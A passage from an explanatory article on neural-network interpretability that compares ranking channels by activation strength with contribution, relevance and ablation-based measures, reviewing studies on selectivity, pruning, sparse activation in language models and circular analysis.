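Melander and colleagues compared activations and contributions on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They ran the images through ResNet-50 and used Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the highest logit on each image. For layers throughout the network, they then added up each channel's contributions over all positions, which gave one number per channel and image.

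To compare how evenly activations and contributions are spread over the channels, they used the Hoyer index:

H = (√n − L1 / L2) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of channels, L1 is the sum of the absolute values and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squares. The index is 0 if all channels have equal values and 1 if only one channel has a value other than zero. For P, R, Q and S, it is 0.29 for the activations and 0.34 for the contributions, so the contributions are slightly sparser.

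In ResNet-50, contributions were sparser than activations at every layer and became sparser with depth. Melander and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of the channels is functionally relevant to each classification. If so, many of the channels active on an image contribute little to the network's top answer. But sparsity only measures how unequal the values are, so the result doesn't establish that an activation ranking picks the wrong channels. The few large contributors could also be the most active channels.

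A more direct problem is that activation ranking ignores the sign of a channel's contribution. Activations after ReLU are never negative, but contributions can be, so a highly active channel can inhibit the output, as R does. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others, though this link weakened with depth. A channel that adds 4 in one part of the image and subtracts 3.8 in another has a net contribution of only 0.2, although it may be very active in both places. Melander and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that early channels need both signs because edges and textures at neighbouring positions are strongly correlated.

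Contributions were similarly sparse in all layers when the output was the difference between the two highest predictions instead of the top logit. The same channels did not necessarily contribute to both outputs, as the example of Q shows.

They also tested whether contributions are better than activations for finding the channels that a class depends on. They trained sparse autoencoders to rewrite each image's channel contributions as a combination of a few recurring groups of channels, called modes, and did the same for activations. The autoencoders reconstructed contributions with an average R² of 0.85 and activations with an average of 0.84, so a difference in fit is unlikely to explain the results.

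For each ImageNet class, they found the mode most correlated with the class and took the channels with the highest weights in it. They removed either those channels or all the others, and measured accuracy on that class and on another class chosen at random. Groups based on contributions worked better in both tests than groups based on activations, and eliminating a class took fewer channels. For "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. The advantage of removing selected channels increased sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network.

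This is good evidence that contributions contain useful information that activations lack. Part of the advantage is built in, because contributions to the top logit depend on which class the network chose, but this is the information that activation ranking leaves out. The comparison is less informative about ranking channels on one photograph, since both methods chose the groups using patterns from thousands of images and class labels. The experiment did not include removing the most active channels on a single image.

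Melander and colleagues found a stranger result in ViT-B, a vision transformer, when they treated its feature dimensions as channels and its image patches as positions. In the main stream of features between blocks, modes based on activations correlated more strongly with the classes than modes based on contributions. Yet in the deeper half of the network, removing the dimensions identified by the activation modes hurt other classes more than the target class. Melander and colleagues think these dimensions may carry information about a class while suppressing the output for it, much as inhibitory neurons can suppress the feature they respond to. The test was small, with six trials of ten classes at each layer and ten images per class, so this explanation needs more support. Still, the result shows that even a strong correlation with a class is poor evidence that a unit supports it.

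### Ranking by relevance

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* ranks channels by relevance, another estimate of contribution. The calculation starts from the logit and works backwards one layer at a time. If a unit j has relevance R_j, and its input i supplies z_ij of its total z_j, then i receives

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

A channel's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from the units it feeds. In the first example, Q contributes 6 to a total of 5, so it receives 6/5 of the logit, which is 6. These fractions become very large when a total is close to zero, so practitioners use modified versions of the rule. The relevance values therefore depend partly on the version they choose.

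Relevance can be zero even when activations are high. Suppose two channels feed a unit in the next layer with weights of 1 and −1. If their activations are 9 and 10 on one image, the weighted sum is −1, ReLU turns it into zero, and neither channel has any relevance through that unit. If their activations are 4 and 1 on another image, the sum is 3 and both channels have some relevance. A ranking by activation would place the first image higher, even though the unit outputs zero for it.

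For example, four channels in a VGG-16 with batch normalization all respond to buttons or keys, and on a photograph of a remote control they were active in partly the same places. Channels 7 and 94, which represent round buttons, had mostly positive relevance for the class "remote control". Channel 357, which represents the keys of a typical keyboard, had negative relevance, and channel 446 had none. On a laptop, channel 357 supported the class "laptop", while the round-button channels counted against it. Channel 446 mattered more for "typewriter keyboard".

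Two of these four channels help the network recognize the remote control, one makes the correct answer less likely, and one is irrelevant to it. Someone who found them near the top of an activation ranking would probably decide that they all help, and the channels' dataset examples, which show buttons and keys, would support that reading.

The same researchers also choose dataset examples by relevance, so that a channel's page shows images where the network used the channel. For one VGG-16 channel, activation and relevance gave quite different impressions. Eight of the ten classes that activated it most were types of car, and the other two were bananas and artichokes. The classes for which it was most relevant were alligator, limousine and crocodile. The channel seems to detect coarse patterns as well as vehicles, and the network uses those patterns more for reptile skin than for vegetables.

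This channel was most relevant on the alligator image, where it ranked second in its layer with 5.1 per cent of the total absolute relevance. It was most strongly activated by an image of an ambulance, but ranked only 27th there, with 0.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that it made no significant contribution to the ambulance decision. That may be too strong, since 0.8 per cent is about four times an equal share among the layer's 512 channels.

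Images chosen by relevance can also make a label more specific. In a photograph of a safe with a watermark, the channels most relevant at the watermark seemed to detect white strokes when researchers looked at examples chosen by activation, but written characters when they looked at examples chosen by relevance. Sorting the examples for one of these channels by class revealed other uses, including puma whiskers and spiderweb threads, so calling it a watermark detector would describe only part of its role.

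A user study found that such explanations can help people who aren't experts. Participants had to judge whether a classifier relied on a black border around the image. With heatmaps for individual channels and examples chosen by relevance, they recognized the reliance in 89.1 per cent of cases and correctly ruled it out in 72.6 per cent. With Grad-CAM, the best of four ordinary heatmap methods, the figures were 74.9 and 52.6 per cent. However, participants rated the relevance-based explanations as the least clear. Each method had only 25 participants. The study also doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing examples by relevance, because no group saw examples chosen by activation.

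### When activation strength tracks contribution

Activation strength is still one of the two factors in activation times gradient. If a channel is zero at every position, the product is zero whatever the gradient, so a researcher using a zero baseline to find what produced a score can leave that channel out. If 300 of 512 channels are zero, this removes more than half of the list. With a mean baseline, the researcher can't leave silent channels out, because silence can contribute as much as it does for T.

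Among active channels, activation strength is a good guide to contribution if their outgoing weights have the same sign and similar sizes. Suppose all the weights in a linear last layer are positive and the largest is at most twice the smallest. A channel that is more than twice as active as another must then contribute more. With weights between 1 and 2, a channel with activation 10 contributes at least 10, and one with activation 4 contributes at most 8. A channel with activation 7 could contribute as little as 7, which is less than the 8 that the channel with activation 4 could contribute.

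Suppose instead that the weights are normally distributed around zero and independent of the activations. Ignoring sign, a channel at 10 would then contribute more than a channel at 4 about 76 per cent of the time, and more than a channel at 7 about 61 per cent of the time. The ranking would still give some information about the size of contributions, especially when activations are far apart, but none about their direction, because the strongest channel would lower the logit half the time.

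Activation strength is a more dependable guide to contribution when comparing one channel across images than when comparing different channels. In a linear last layer, the channel's weight is the same for every image, so doubling its activation doubles its contribution. In deeper layers, the gradient varies with the image, but some of the relationship remains. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* reports a correlation of 0.547 between activation and relevance across images for one strongly active neuron in a ResNet. The correlation between the average activation and average relevance of different neurons in one channel was only 0.111. These figures come from a single neuron and a single channel, so they illustrate the difference but don't establish how large it usually is.

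## How well activation strength predicts the effect of changing a unit

The contribution methods estimate the effect of changing a unit. A more direct check is to change the unit, measure the effect, and compare it with a ranking made beforehand. Researchers have done this often, but rarely with a ranking by activation strength on one input. Most ranked units by average strength over many inputs or by selectivity, which is how much more a unit activates for one class than for others. A unit can rank high by one measure and low by another, so a result about one ranking is only indirect evidence about the others.

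### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ranked units by selectivity. They calculated each unit's mean activation for every class, averaging over all positions if the unit was a channel, and then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the mean for the class that activates the unit most and μ_rest is the mean over all other classes. The result is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

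Selectivity is different from strength. Suppose unit K has a mean activation of 9 for bedrooms and 7 for everything else. Its selectivity is the difference between these means divided by their sum, or 2 / 16 = 0.125. Unit L has a mean of 0.09 for waterfalls and 0.01 for everything else, so its selectivity is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8. L is far more selective, although K's mean activation for bedrooms is 100 times L's for waterfalls. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten doesn't change its selectivity, which avoids the problem of scale.

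Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this increase in error was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to raise the error less. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than unselective ones. The results were similar with mutual information, which also counts a unit's information about several classes. Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network may not need individually selective units to perform well.

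Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on 365 types of scene. Unit 115 in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15 points.

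These figures are consistent because overall accuracy is the average over the classes. The two losses alone lower it by (23 + 15) / 365, or about 0.1 points. Even if removing a unit took one class from 100 per cent to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points. This averaging explains much of the disagreement, but probably not the result on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the same loss would lower overall accuracy by 10 points, yet Morcos and colleagues still found that selective channels mattered less.

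Other units follow the same pattern as the bed unit. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points, and for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes will turn up some large drops by chance, since Zhou and colleagues had only 200 validation images per class. But they also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the layer's channels, and this lowered accuracy on the worst-hit classes less than removing single units did.

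Their correlations treat a drop in accuracy as a negative change. Selectivity correlated positively with the change in overall accuracy, meaning that removing more selective units tended to do less damage overall, as Morcos and colleagues had found. But it correlated negatively, and particularly strongly, with the change for the worst-hit class, so removing more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for whichever class was hit hardest.

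Selectivity also helped predict which class would be worst hit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets, using each unit's selectivity for every class, and tested it on the units of two more. It predicted the worst-hit class correctly 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing.

They also removed several units together for each class, in order, starting with the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 per cent on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent, while removing random units had a negligible effect. The order came from measuring the effects of removing units, so the experiment shows that a few units matter a great deal to a class, but not that a ranking that takes little compute would find them.

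The two papers mostly agree on the facts. The bed unit barely affects overall accuracy but is important for recognizing bedrooms, so a claim that a unit is important should specify the behaviour it is important for. Neither paper tested activation strength. A unit's preference for a class does predict which class will be recognized less accurately without it, which is encouraging for activation ranking. However, identifying a preference requires comparing classes, and a list of raw activations from one photograph doesn't provide that comparison.

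### Strength and selectivity together

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) report more favourable evidence for strength in *Much Easier Said Than Done*. For each layer and class, they divided the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each of those into four by average activation over all images. They removed one of the 16 groups at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranked guesses.

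Removing the group with the highest selectivity and, within that, the highest activation usually did the most damage. This held for 50 classes in AlexNet and for eight classes each in VGG-16, ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2. In one layer of AlexNet, removing this group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. For "junco", removing any group in any layer lowered the rank by no more than 60 places. Removing neighbouring groups typically did far less damage, so importance didn't rise smoothly with selectivity or activation. In MobileNetV2, groups with high activation were consistently important.

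Hayne and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognize each class from the activations of one group at a time. The classifiers worked well with groups that respond strongly to the class, and also with groups that respond more to everything else. But removing groups of the second kind did not affect the network's ability to identify the class. So being able to read a class from a unit's activations doesn't show that the network uses that unit to recognize the class.

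There are two reasons to be cautious about the result for strength. First, Hayne and colleagues measured selectivity as a difference between mean activations, not as a ratio. By that definition K scores 2 and L scores 0.08, whereas Morcos and colleagues' formula ranks L above K. Hayne and colleagues' measures of strength and selectivity therefore both favour units with large activations. Second, setting a large activation to zero changes the next layer's input more than setting a small one to zero, so some of the damage is expected whatever the weights are. That is a real reason for strength to predict importance, but each group contained a sixteenth of the layer, and the experiment doesn't show which units in the group were responsible.

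### Pruning criteria

Pruning research makes the comparison more directly, because people who want to shrink a network need a quick way to estimate which channels it can do without. Molchanov and colleagues first retrained VGG-16 to recognize 200 species of bird, reaching 72.2 per cent accuracy. They then removed each channel in turn and recorded the change in the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They called the resulting order the oracle ranking and used it as the standard for judging criteria that need less computation.

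One of those criteria was mean activation over the training images, which is a ranking by average strength. Another was the size of a channel's weights. The one they proposed multiplies activation by gradient, as contribution methods do, but takes the gradient of the loss instead of a logit:

score = | (1 / M) · Σ a(x, y) · ∂L / ∂a(x, y) |

where L is the loss, M is the number of positions in the map, and the score is averaged over the images. Molchanov and colleagues report that this criterion pruned large networks better than either activation or weight size.

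In a well-trained network, the average gradient of the loss is close to zero, so a channel's effects on different images tend to cancel unless we average their absolute values. If removing a channel would raise the loss by 2 on half of the images and lower it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero, but its average absolute effect is 2. If the effects follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the average absolute effect is σ · √(2/π), or about 0.8σ. A channel can therefore affect the loss on almost every image but have no effect on average, and the sign of its effect on one image is a poor predictor of the sign on the next.

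Importance averaged over many images is at least stable. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) calculated one oracle ranking from training images and another from test images, and found a correlation of 95.67 per cent between them. Pruning ResNet-101 with a gradient-based score reduced the work per image from 7.80 to 4.70 billion operations and raised the error rate only from 22.63 to 22.65 per cent. Cutting further to 2.85 billion operations raised the error rate to 24.05 per cent.

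Good accuracy after pruning is weak evidence that the criterion identified unimportant parts, because researchers normally retrain a pruned network and the remaining weights can take over. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared the scores of the removed parameters with the network's final test accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.046 (p = 0.39) for the gradient-based score and −0.006 (p = 0.91) for weight magnitude, so neither score appears to have predicted the final accuracy. The paper says the sign was as expected for weight magnitude but not for the gradient-based score, though both signs could easily be due to chance. Researchers who want to know what a unit does in the current network should measure the effect of changing it before any retraining.

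Weight size, unlike activation strength, can be measured without any images. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted the damage both to overall accuracy and to the worst-hit class, which selectivity did not. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of weight size in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They removed single weights and found that the largest 10 per cent overlapped by at most about 25 per cent with the 10 per cent that most affected accuracy. Chance would give 10 per cent, so weight size carries some information, but choosing the largest weights misses at least about three-quarters of the important ones.

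That study concerns individual weights, while a channel in VGG-16 can have thousands. Chen and colleagues caution that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, so their list of important weights is least reliable for the larger networks. The sum of a channel's incoming weights also depends on the channel's scale, as its activations do.

### Setting small activations to zero

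Some of the best evidence that activation strength predicts the effect of changing a unit comes from attempts to reduce the computation language models need. For each piece of text, these methods keep the most active neurons and set the others to zero, so they can skip the calculations that depend on the zeroed neurons. Like activation ranking, this ranks neurons by strength on the current input, and it tests whether the lowest-ranked neurons matter.

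Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, switched off neurons and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning. OPT-6.7B, an older model, lost less than 5 per cent of its accuracy with more than 60 per cent of its neurons switched off. Two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-2, lost a lot of accuracy with less than 20 per cent switched off.

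The difference is largely due to the activation functions. OPT uses ReLU, so many of its neurons are already at zero and switching them off changes nothing. The newer models use smoother functions that almost never output exactly zero. VGG-16 uses ReLU, like OPT.

A network can keep its accuracy after losing its small nonzero activations even if the ranking puts its strongest units in the wrong order. For example, suppose a layer has 900 units with an activation of 0.001 and 100 units with activations between 5 and 10, and all outgoing weights are between −2 and 2. The 900 weak units together can change the next unit's sum by at most 900 × 0.001 × 2 = 1.8, while one strong unit can change it by up to 20. Discarding the weak units is therefore fairly safe, whether or not the strong ones are ranked correctly.

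Among the 100 strong units, activations differ by at most a factor of two, but weights can differ by a factor of 100 or more, so the order of the units' contributions depends mainly on the weights. Discarding units requires separating the top 100 from the rest, while picking three to inspect requires knowing the order within the top 100. Good results at discarding units are therefore only weak evidence that activation strength is a good way to choose which units to inspect.

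Song and colleagues also compared activation strength with activation times gradient, which at first sight should be better. They asked four models open-ended questions and scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer. The table gives scores with 100, 90 and 50 per cent of neurons active.

| Model | All neurons | 90%, by strength | 90%, by activation × gradient | 50%, by strength | 50%, by activation × gradient | 50%, corrected score |
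|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 33.9 | 24.0 | 31.4 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 29.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 10.72 | 10.71 | 11.8 | 6.95 | 0.96 | 8.04 |
| MobiLlama-0.5B | 5.45 | 5.39 | 1.23 | 2.86 | 1.07 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.52 | 14.95 | 20.73 | 13.58 | 4.2 | 24.48 |

With only a tenth of the neurons off, ranking by activation times gradient did better than ranking by strength in three of the four models. But strength did better in all four models at every setting from 20 to 70 per cent off, often by a wide margin. The scores are noisy (ranked by strength, Phi-2 did slightly better with half its neurons off than with a tenth off), but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be noise.

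A likely explanation is that a gradient describes the effect of changing one neuron slightly while all the others stay the same. Switching off thousands of neurons at once violates that assumption. Song and colleagues found that switching off neurons in earlier layers can change the remaining neurons' attribution scores enough to alter their ranking. The effect was larger for ordinary neurons than for attention heads, which move information between tokens, because there are many more neurons and their ranks are easier to disturb.

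Their corrected score, which performed best at 50 per cent in every model, adds a second term to activation times gradient:

score_i = a_i · ∂F / ∂a_i + ½ · |a_i| · √( Σ_k (∂F / ∂a_k)² )

where F is the model's output and the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. The square root is the same number for every neuron in a layer, so within a layer the correction simply adds credit for activation strength. It can be a large addition. If all the gradients in a layer of 10,240 neurons were the same size, the second term would be about 50 times as large as the first, and the ranking would be almost the same as a ranking by strength. Since the results differ clearly from those for strength, the gradients are presumably very uneven.

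These results support activation strength more than Song and colleagues' criticism of it might suggest. Activation strength predicts fairly reliably which neurons can be removed together without much harm to the model, and the best score they tested uses it twice. They did not test whether the most active neurons are the ones whose individual removal changes the output most.

### Neurons and latents in language models

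Researchers who want to understand a particular behaviour, rather than save computation, do need the highest-ranked units, and they mostly use contributions to find them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B prefer a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by activation times gradient, calculating the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that treats most nonlinear steps as linear.

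They then tested the ranking on the original model in two ways. In the first test, they kept the top neurons and set all the others to their means. In the second, they did the reverse. With about 200 top neurons, the first test preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and the second removed nearly all of it. The model has about 459,000 such neurons for each token, so the ranking was very good at finding a small group that controls this behaviour.

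It is less clear how much worse a ranking by activation would have done, because Arora and colleagues didn't include one. They point out that earlier work by Ameisen and colleagues chose neurons by an activation threshold but didn't also try choosing them by attribution. A comparison that changed only the ranking method would be more informative than either study alone.

High contribution has some of the same problems as high activation. Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons that appeared in their results for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active and seemed to carry no useful information about any particular task, so the researchers excluded them by hand. The experiments that found them measured contributions relative to a baseline of zero, which counts all of a constant response as contribution.

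Contributions also need to be checked by intervention. On the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", attribution selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, and multiplied each group's activations by various factors. Adjusting five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched their descriptions. Weakening the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Adjusting the sixth group, which seemed to represent the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer. Adjusting a single neuron had a clearer effect, changing the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

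Sparse autoencoder latents are a special case because so few are active on any given token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), one autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 has 131,072 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. Checking which latents are above zero rules out more than 99.9 per cent of them. To choose among the rest, the researchers wrote a prompt, listed words they did and did not want to explain, and sorted the latents by activation times the gradient of the difference between the two sets of logits. This led them to a latent for profanity. Forcing it to negative values greatly reduced profanity, although some remained where the model was copying from the prompt.

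*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also proposes using gradients to identify influential latents. The profanity test confirms that the chosen latent affects the output, but it doesn't show that a ranking by activation would have missed that latent. If the prompt was full of profanity, the profanity latent might well have been among the most active too.

### The limits of ablation

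All these tests use the effect of removing a unit as the ground truth. This is reasonable for predicting what removal does, but a unit can contribute to the computation and still appear unimportant when it is the only one removed.

Removing a strongly active channel may have little effect, most often because another channel carries the same information, as when two channels respond to the same eye. Dropout, a common training method that switches off random units at each step, can encourage this redundancy. Morcos and colleagues note that a network can withstand dropout by keeping copies of the same information in several units. They trained small networks with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and each lost little training accuracy until they removed a larger share of its units than the dropout rate.

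Redundancy may explain some of the conflicting results on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study by Amjad and colleagues, which agreed with Morcos and colleagues that selective units were not especially important when removed one at a time. When several units were removed together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that redundancy makes studies of single units hard to interpret. If so, removing a selective or strongly active unit may have little effect only because other units can do the same job.

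Later layers can also cancel the effect of a change. Suppose a channel contributes −1 to a unit in the next layer whose sum is −3. Removing the channel raises the sum to −2, but ReLU turns both sums into zero, so nothing after that unit changes. On another image, where the sum is 0.5, removing the channel triples the unit's output to 1.5. Ablating a channel on one image can therefore miss an effect that appears on similar images.

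The network can compensate more thoroughly for missing units during training. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single unit from that layer did much less damage to the worst-hit class, but removing one from the layer before did more. The network's overall accuracy was 2 per cent lower than without the extra dropout. So two networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they depend on single units, and in which layers those units are.

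*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* raises a related objection. A trained network's weights depend on the unit being there, so removing it can't show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by training networks with a penalty on selectivity. In a follow-up, they found that less selective networks were more robust to natural-looking corruption of the images. Their method addresses a different question from ablation, though, and doesn't help with choosing units to inspect in an existing network.

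The effect of ablation also depends on the replacement value, which may be unlike anything that later layers received in training. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their mean activation did more damage than setting them to zero, the opposite of the result for massive activations. This makes sense for units that are usually at zero. A channel that is at 10 on 7 per cent of images and at zero on the rest has a mean of 0.7. Setting it to zero changes nothing on 93 per cent of images, while setting it to 0.7 gives it a false response on all of them. A ranking that matches the results of only one kind of ablation is therefore somewhat suspect.

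Finally, a role can be spread over many channels. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, point out that neurons rarely fire alone and often represent concepts together. In the first layer of GoogLeNet, they found patterns of activation across several channels that correspond to the angle of an edge, how closely spaced the edges are, and which side is dark. No single channel covers the full range of edge angles, so if one were removed, the others would still respond to similar angles.

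Ablating units one at a time can badly underrate a group whose members each have a small effect. If 100 channels each add 0.1 to a logit, removing any one lowers it by 0.1, which may never change an answer, but removing all of them lowers it by 10. A single channel that adds 2 would rank far above every member of the group, although the group has five times the effect. Activation ranking can also underrate the group if each channel responds only weakly. The remedy in both cases is to test units together, which requires some reason to think they belong together.

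## What one image can establish about a channel

A single image can establish facts about how the network processed that image. A researcher can read a channel's activation, see where in the image it responded, and remove the channel to measure the effect on a logit. These measurements don't need to be repeated, because a trained network normally gives the same values each time it processes the same image.

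More general claims, such as "this channel detects dogs" or "the network needs this channel to recognize dogs", are harder to establish from one image. They cover images that the researcher hasn't run, so the test image has to be representative of those images.

### A dog on grass

A test image of a dog on a sunny lawn contains the shape of a dog, the texture of fur, a green background and hard shadows. Any of these could cause a strong response in a channel. If each can be present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and the image shows only one.

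The table gives invented activation strengths for four channels on four photographs.

| Channel | Dog on grass | Dog on wooden floor | Grass, no dog | Wooden floor, no dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| W | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| X | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four channels tie on the first photograph. The other photographs show that U responds to the dog, V to the grass, W to either one, and X mainly to the two together. Seeing this pattern requires all four photographs. Adding a dog raises W by 0 on grass and by 8 on the floor, and raises X by 7 on grass and by 1 on the floor. The dog's average effect is 4 for both channels, so a researcher who looked only at that average could not tell W from X.

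U could still be a fur detector, since the dog on the wooden floor also has fur. Photographs of a fur rug and of a plaster dog would separate fur from shape. One photograph of each kind is also too few, because the floor might be darker than the lawn, or the second dog might be closer to the camera. With 20 of each, such chance differences should roughly average out.

If suitable photographs are hard to find, a researcher can edit the original. Cutting out the dog and pasting it onto a floor leaves an unnatural outline, and some channels may respond to it. The fair comparison is therefore with the same cut-out pasted onto a different lawn, which also has the outline. MathWorks' closed-eye photograph allowed a similar comparison without editing, because one feature changed while most of the face stayed the same.

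### Choosing and testing on the same image

Suppose a researcher picks the channel that responds most strongly to a dog photograph, then cites that response as evidence that the channel detects dogs. This uses the same observation to choose the channel and to interpret it, which is a problem because some channel had to respond most strongly, whatever the channels detect.

Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues define it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) as using the same data to select something and then to analyse it. One of their examples is close to activation ranking, with researchers recording from many neurons but analysing in depth only those with certain response properties.

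Kriegeskorte and colleagues used brain scans to show how badly an analysis can go wrong when it selects and tests voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) on the same data. People looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The researchers used the whole dataset to choose voxels whose activity differed between conditions, then split the scans into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier could tell from these voxels both what kind of object people saw and which task they were doing, with over 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50.

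The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the team chose the voxels independently of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 per cent but remained significant. The task finding was therefore an artefact, and the object finding was real but inflated.

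Selection can distort a result even when it finds the right place. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, then compared A with B in the same data. In 20 of 100 runs, they found a difference significant at the 5 per cent level, although none existed. Such analyses were common at the time. Of the 134 brain-scan papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since the distortion may often have been small.

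A trained network has no measurement noise, but variation from one image to the next takes its place in the comparison. Suppose all 512 channels of a layer have the same average response to dogs, 5, and each varies independently between dog photographs with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 512 normally distributed values is on average about three standard deviations above the mean, so the strongest channel on any one photograph will be at about 8. That channel's expected response to the next dog photograph is still 5, the same as every other channel's.

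Real channels do differ in their averages, so their values shrink only part of the way. If both the averages and the variation between images follow normal distributions, the expected value on a new image is

μ + (x − μ) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where x is the channel's value on the test image, μ is the mean of all the channels' averages, τ is the standard deviation of those averages, and σ is the standard deviation of one channel between images. With μ = 5, τ = 2 and σ = 1.5, the fraction is 4 / 6.25 = 0.64, so a channel at 12 should be at about 9.5 on the next dog. Averaging over ten photographs divides σ² by ten, which raises the fraction to 0.95. A channel that averages 12 over the ten should then be at about 11.6 on a new one.

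The weakest channels, by contrast, tend to activate more strongly on new images. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar error in which researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, and the neurons that started low appear to respond more afterwards.

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen channels on new images. If the channels' values on two photographs are unrelated, we should expect only 0.05 of 512 channels to be in the top 1 per cent of their own range both times. Another remedy is to analyse every channel. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that analysing every location in the brain avoids the problem, provided that the analysis allows for the number of tests. In a network, this takes little extra computation because one forward pass produces the activations of all the channels.

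However, testing a channel on new photographs of dogs on lawns only rules out that it responded to something peculiar to the first photograph. Channel V, which responds to grass, would activate on all of them.

### Counting the strongest channels in a class

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, extended activation ranking to all of ImageNet, about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. They ran the images through GoogLeNet and recorded each channel's maximum activation on each image. They chose the maximum to measure how strongly a concept is present, and because they thought a mean might understate relevant channels. For each class, they then counted the images on which each channel was among the strongest in its layer.

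Hohman and colleagues considered two rules for deciding which channels count as the strongest. One records a fixed number of channels per image. The other adds up the maximum activations of all the channels in the layer, then records channels from the strongest down until their combined maximum activations exceed a set share of that total. They used 3 per cent of the total activation, not of the number of channels.

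Suppose one channel in a layer of 512 is at 60 and the other 511 add up to 1,440. Three per cent of the total is 45, so the strongest channel passes the threshold alone. On another image every channel is at 3, the total is 1,536, and it takes 16 channels to pass 46.08. A rule that always records five would add four much weaker channels on the first image and pick five of the 512 tied ones on the second. Hohman and colleagues preferred the percentage rule for this reason, and because they saw that a few channels often had much higher maxima than the rest. (Their formula stops just before the threshold, so it would record nothing on the first image. Their description in words includes the channel that crosses it.)

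Neither rule corrects for channels that are high on every image. Hohman and colleagues found five such channels, all in early layers, that were strongly active whatever the image showed. One, channel 67 of the layer mixed3a, responded to the frame of the picture. They excluded all five and reran the analysis because these channels had wrongly appeared important for many classes. Comparing each channel's count for one class with its counts for the others would find such channels more systematically.

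Using many images also doesn't separate things that usually appear together. For the tench, a fish, the early layers showed detectors for fingers, hands and people, and detectors for fish and scales didn't appear until the middle layer mixed4d, because most of the photographs show a person holding the fish. For lionfish, which people rarely hold because of their venomous spines, there were no detectors for people.

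This is a useful discovery about the dataset, and it gives a good reason to suspect that the network relies on hands. Hohman and colleagues go further, stating that the tench prediction depends on a feature for hands holding fish. Besides measuring activation, they estimate how strongly each channel drives channels in the next layer. But they don't report measuring the tench score after removing the hand channels, or on photographs of a tench without hands. If most photographs of a class contain hands, hand detectors will be highly active for that class whether or not the network uses them to recognize it.

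### Correlation with the class score

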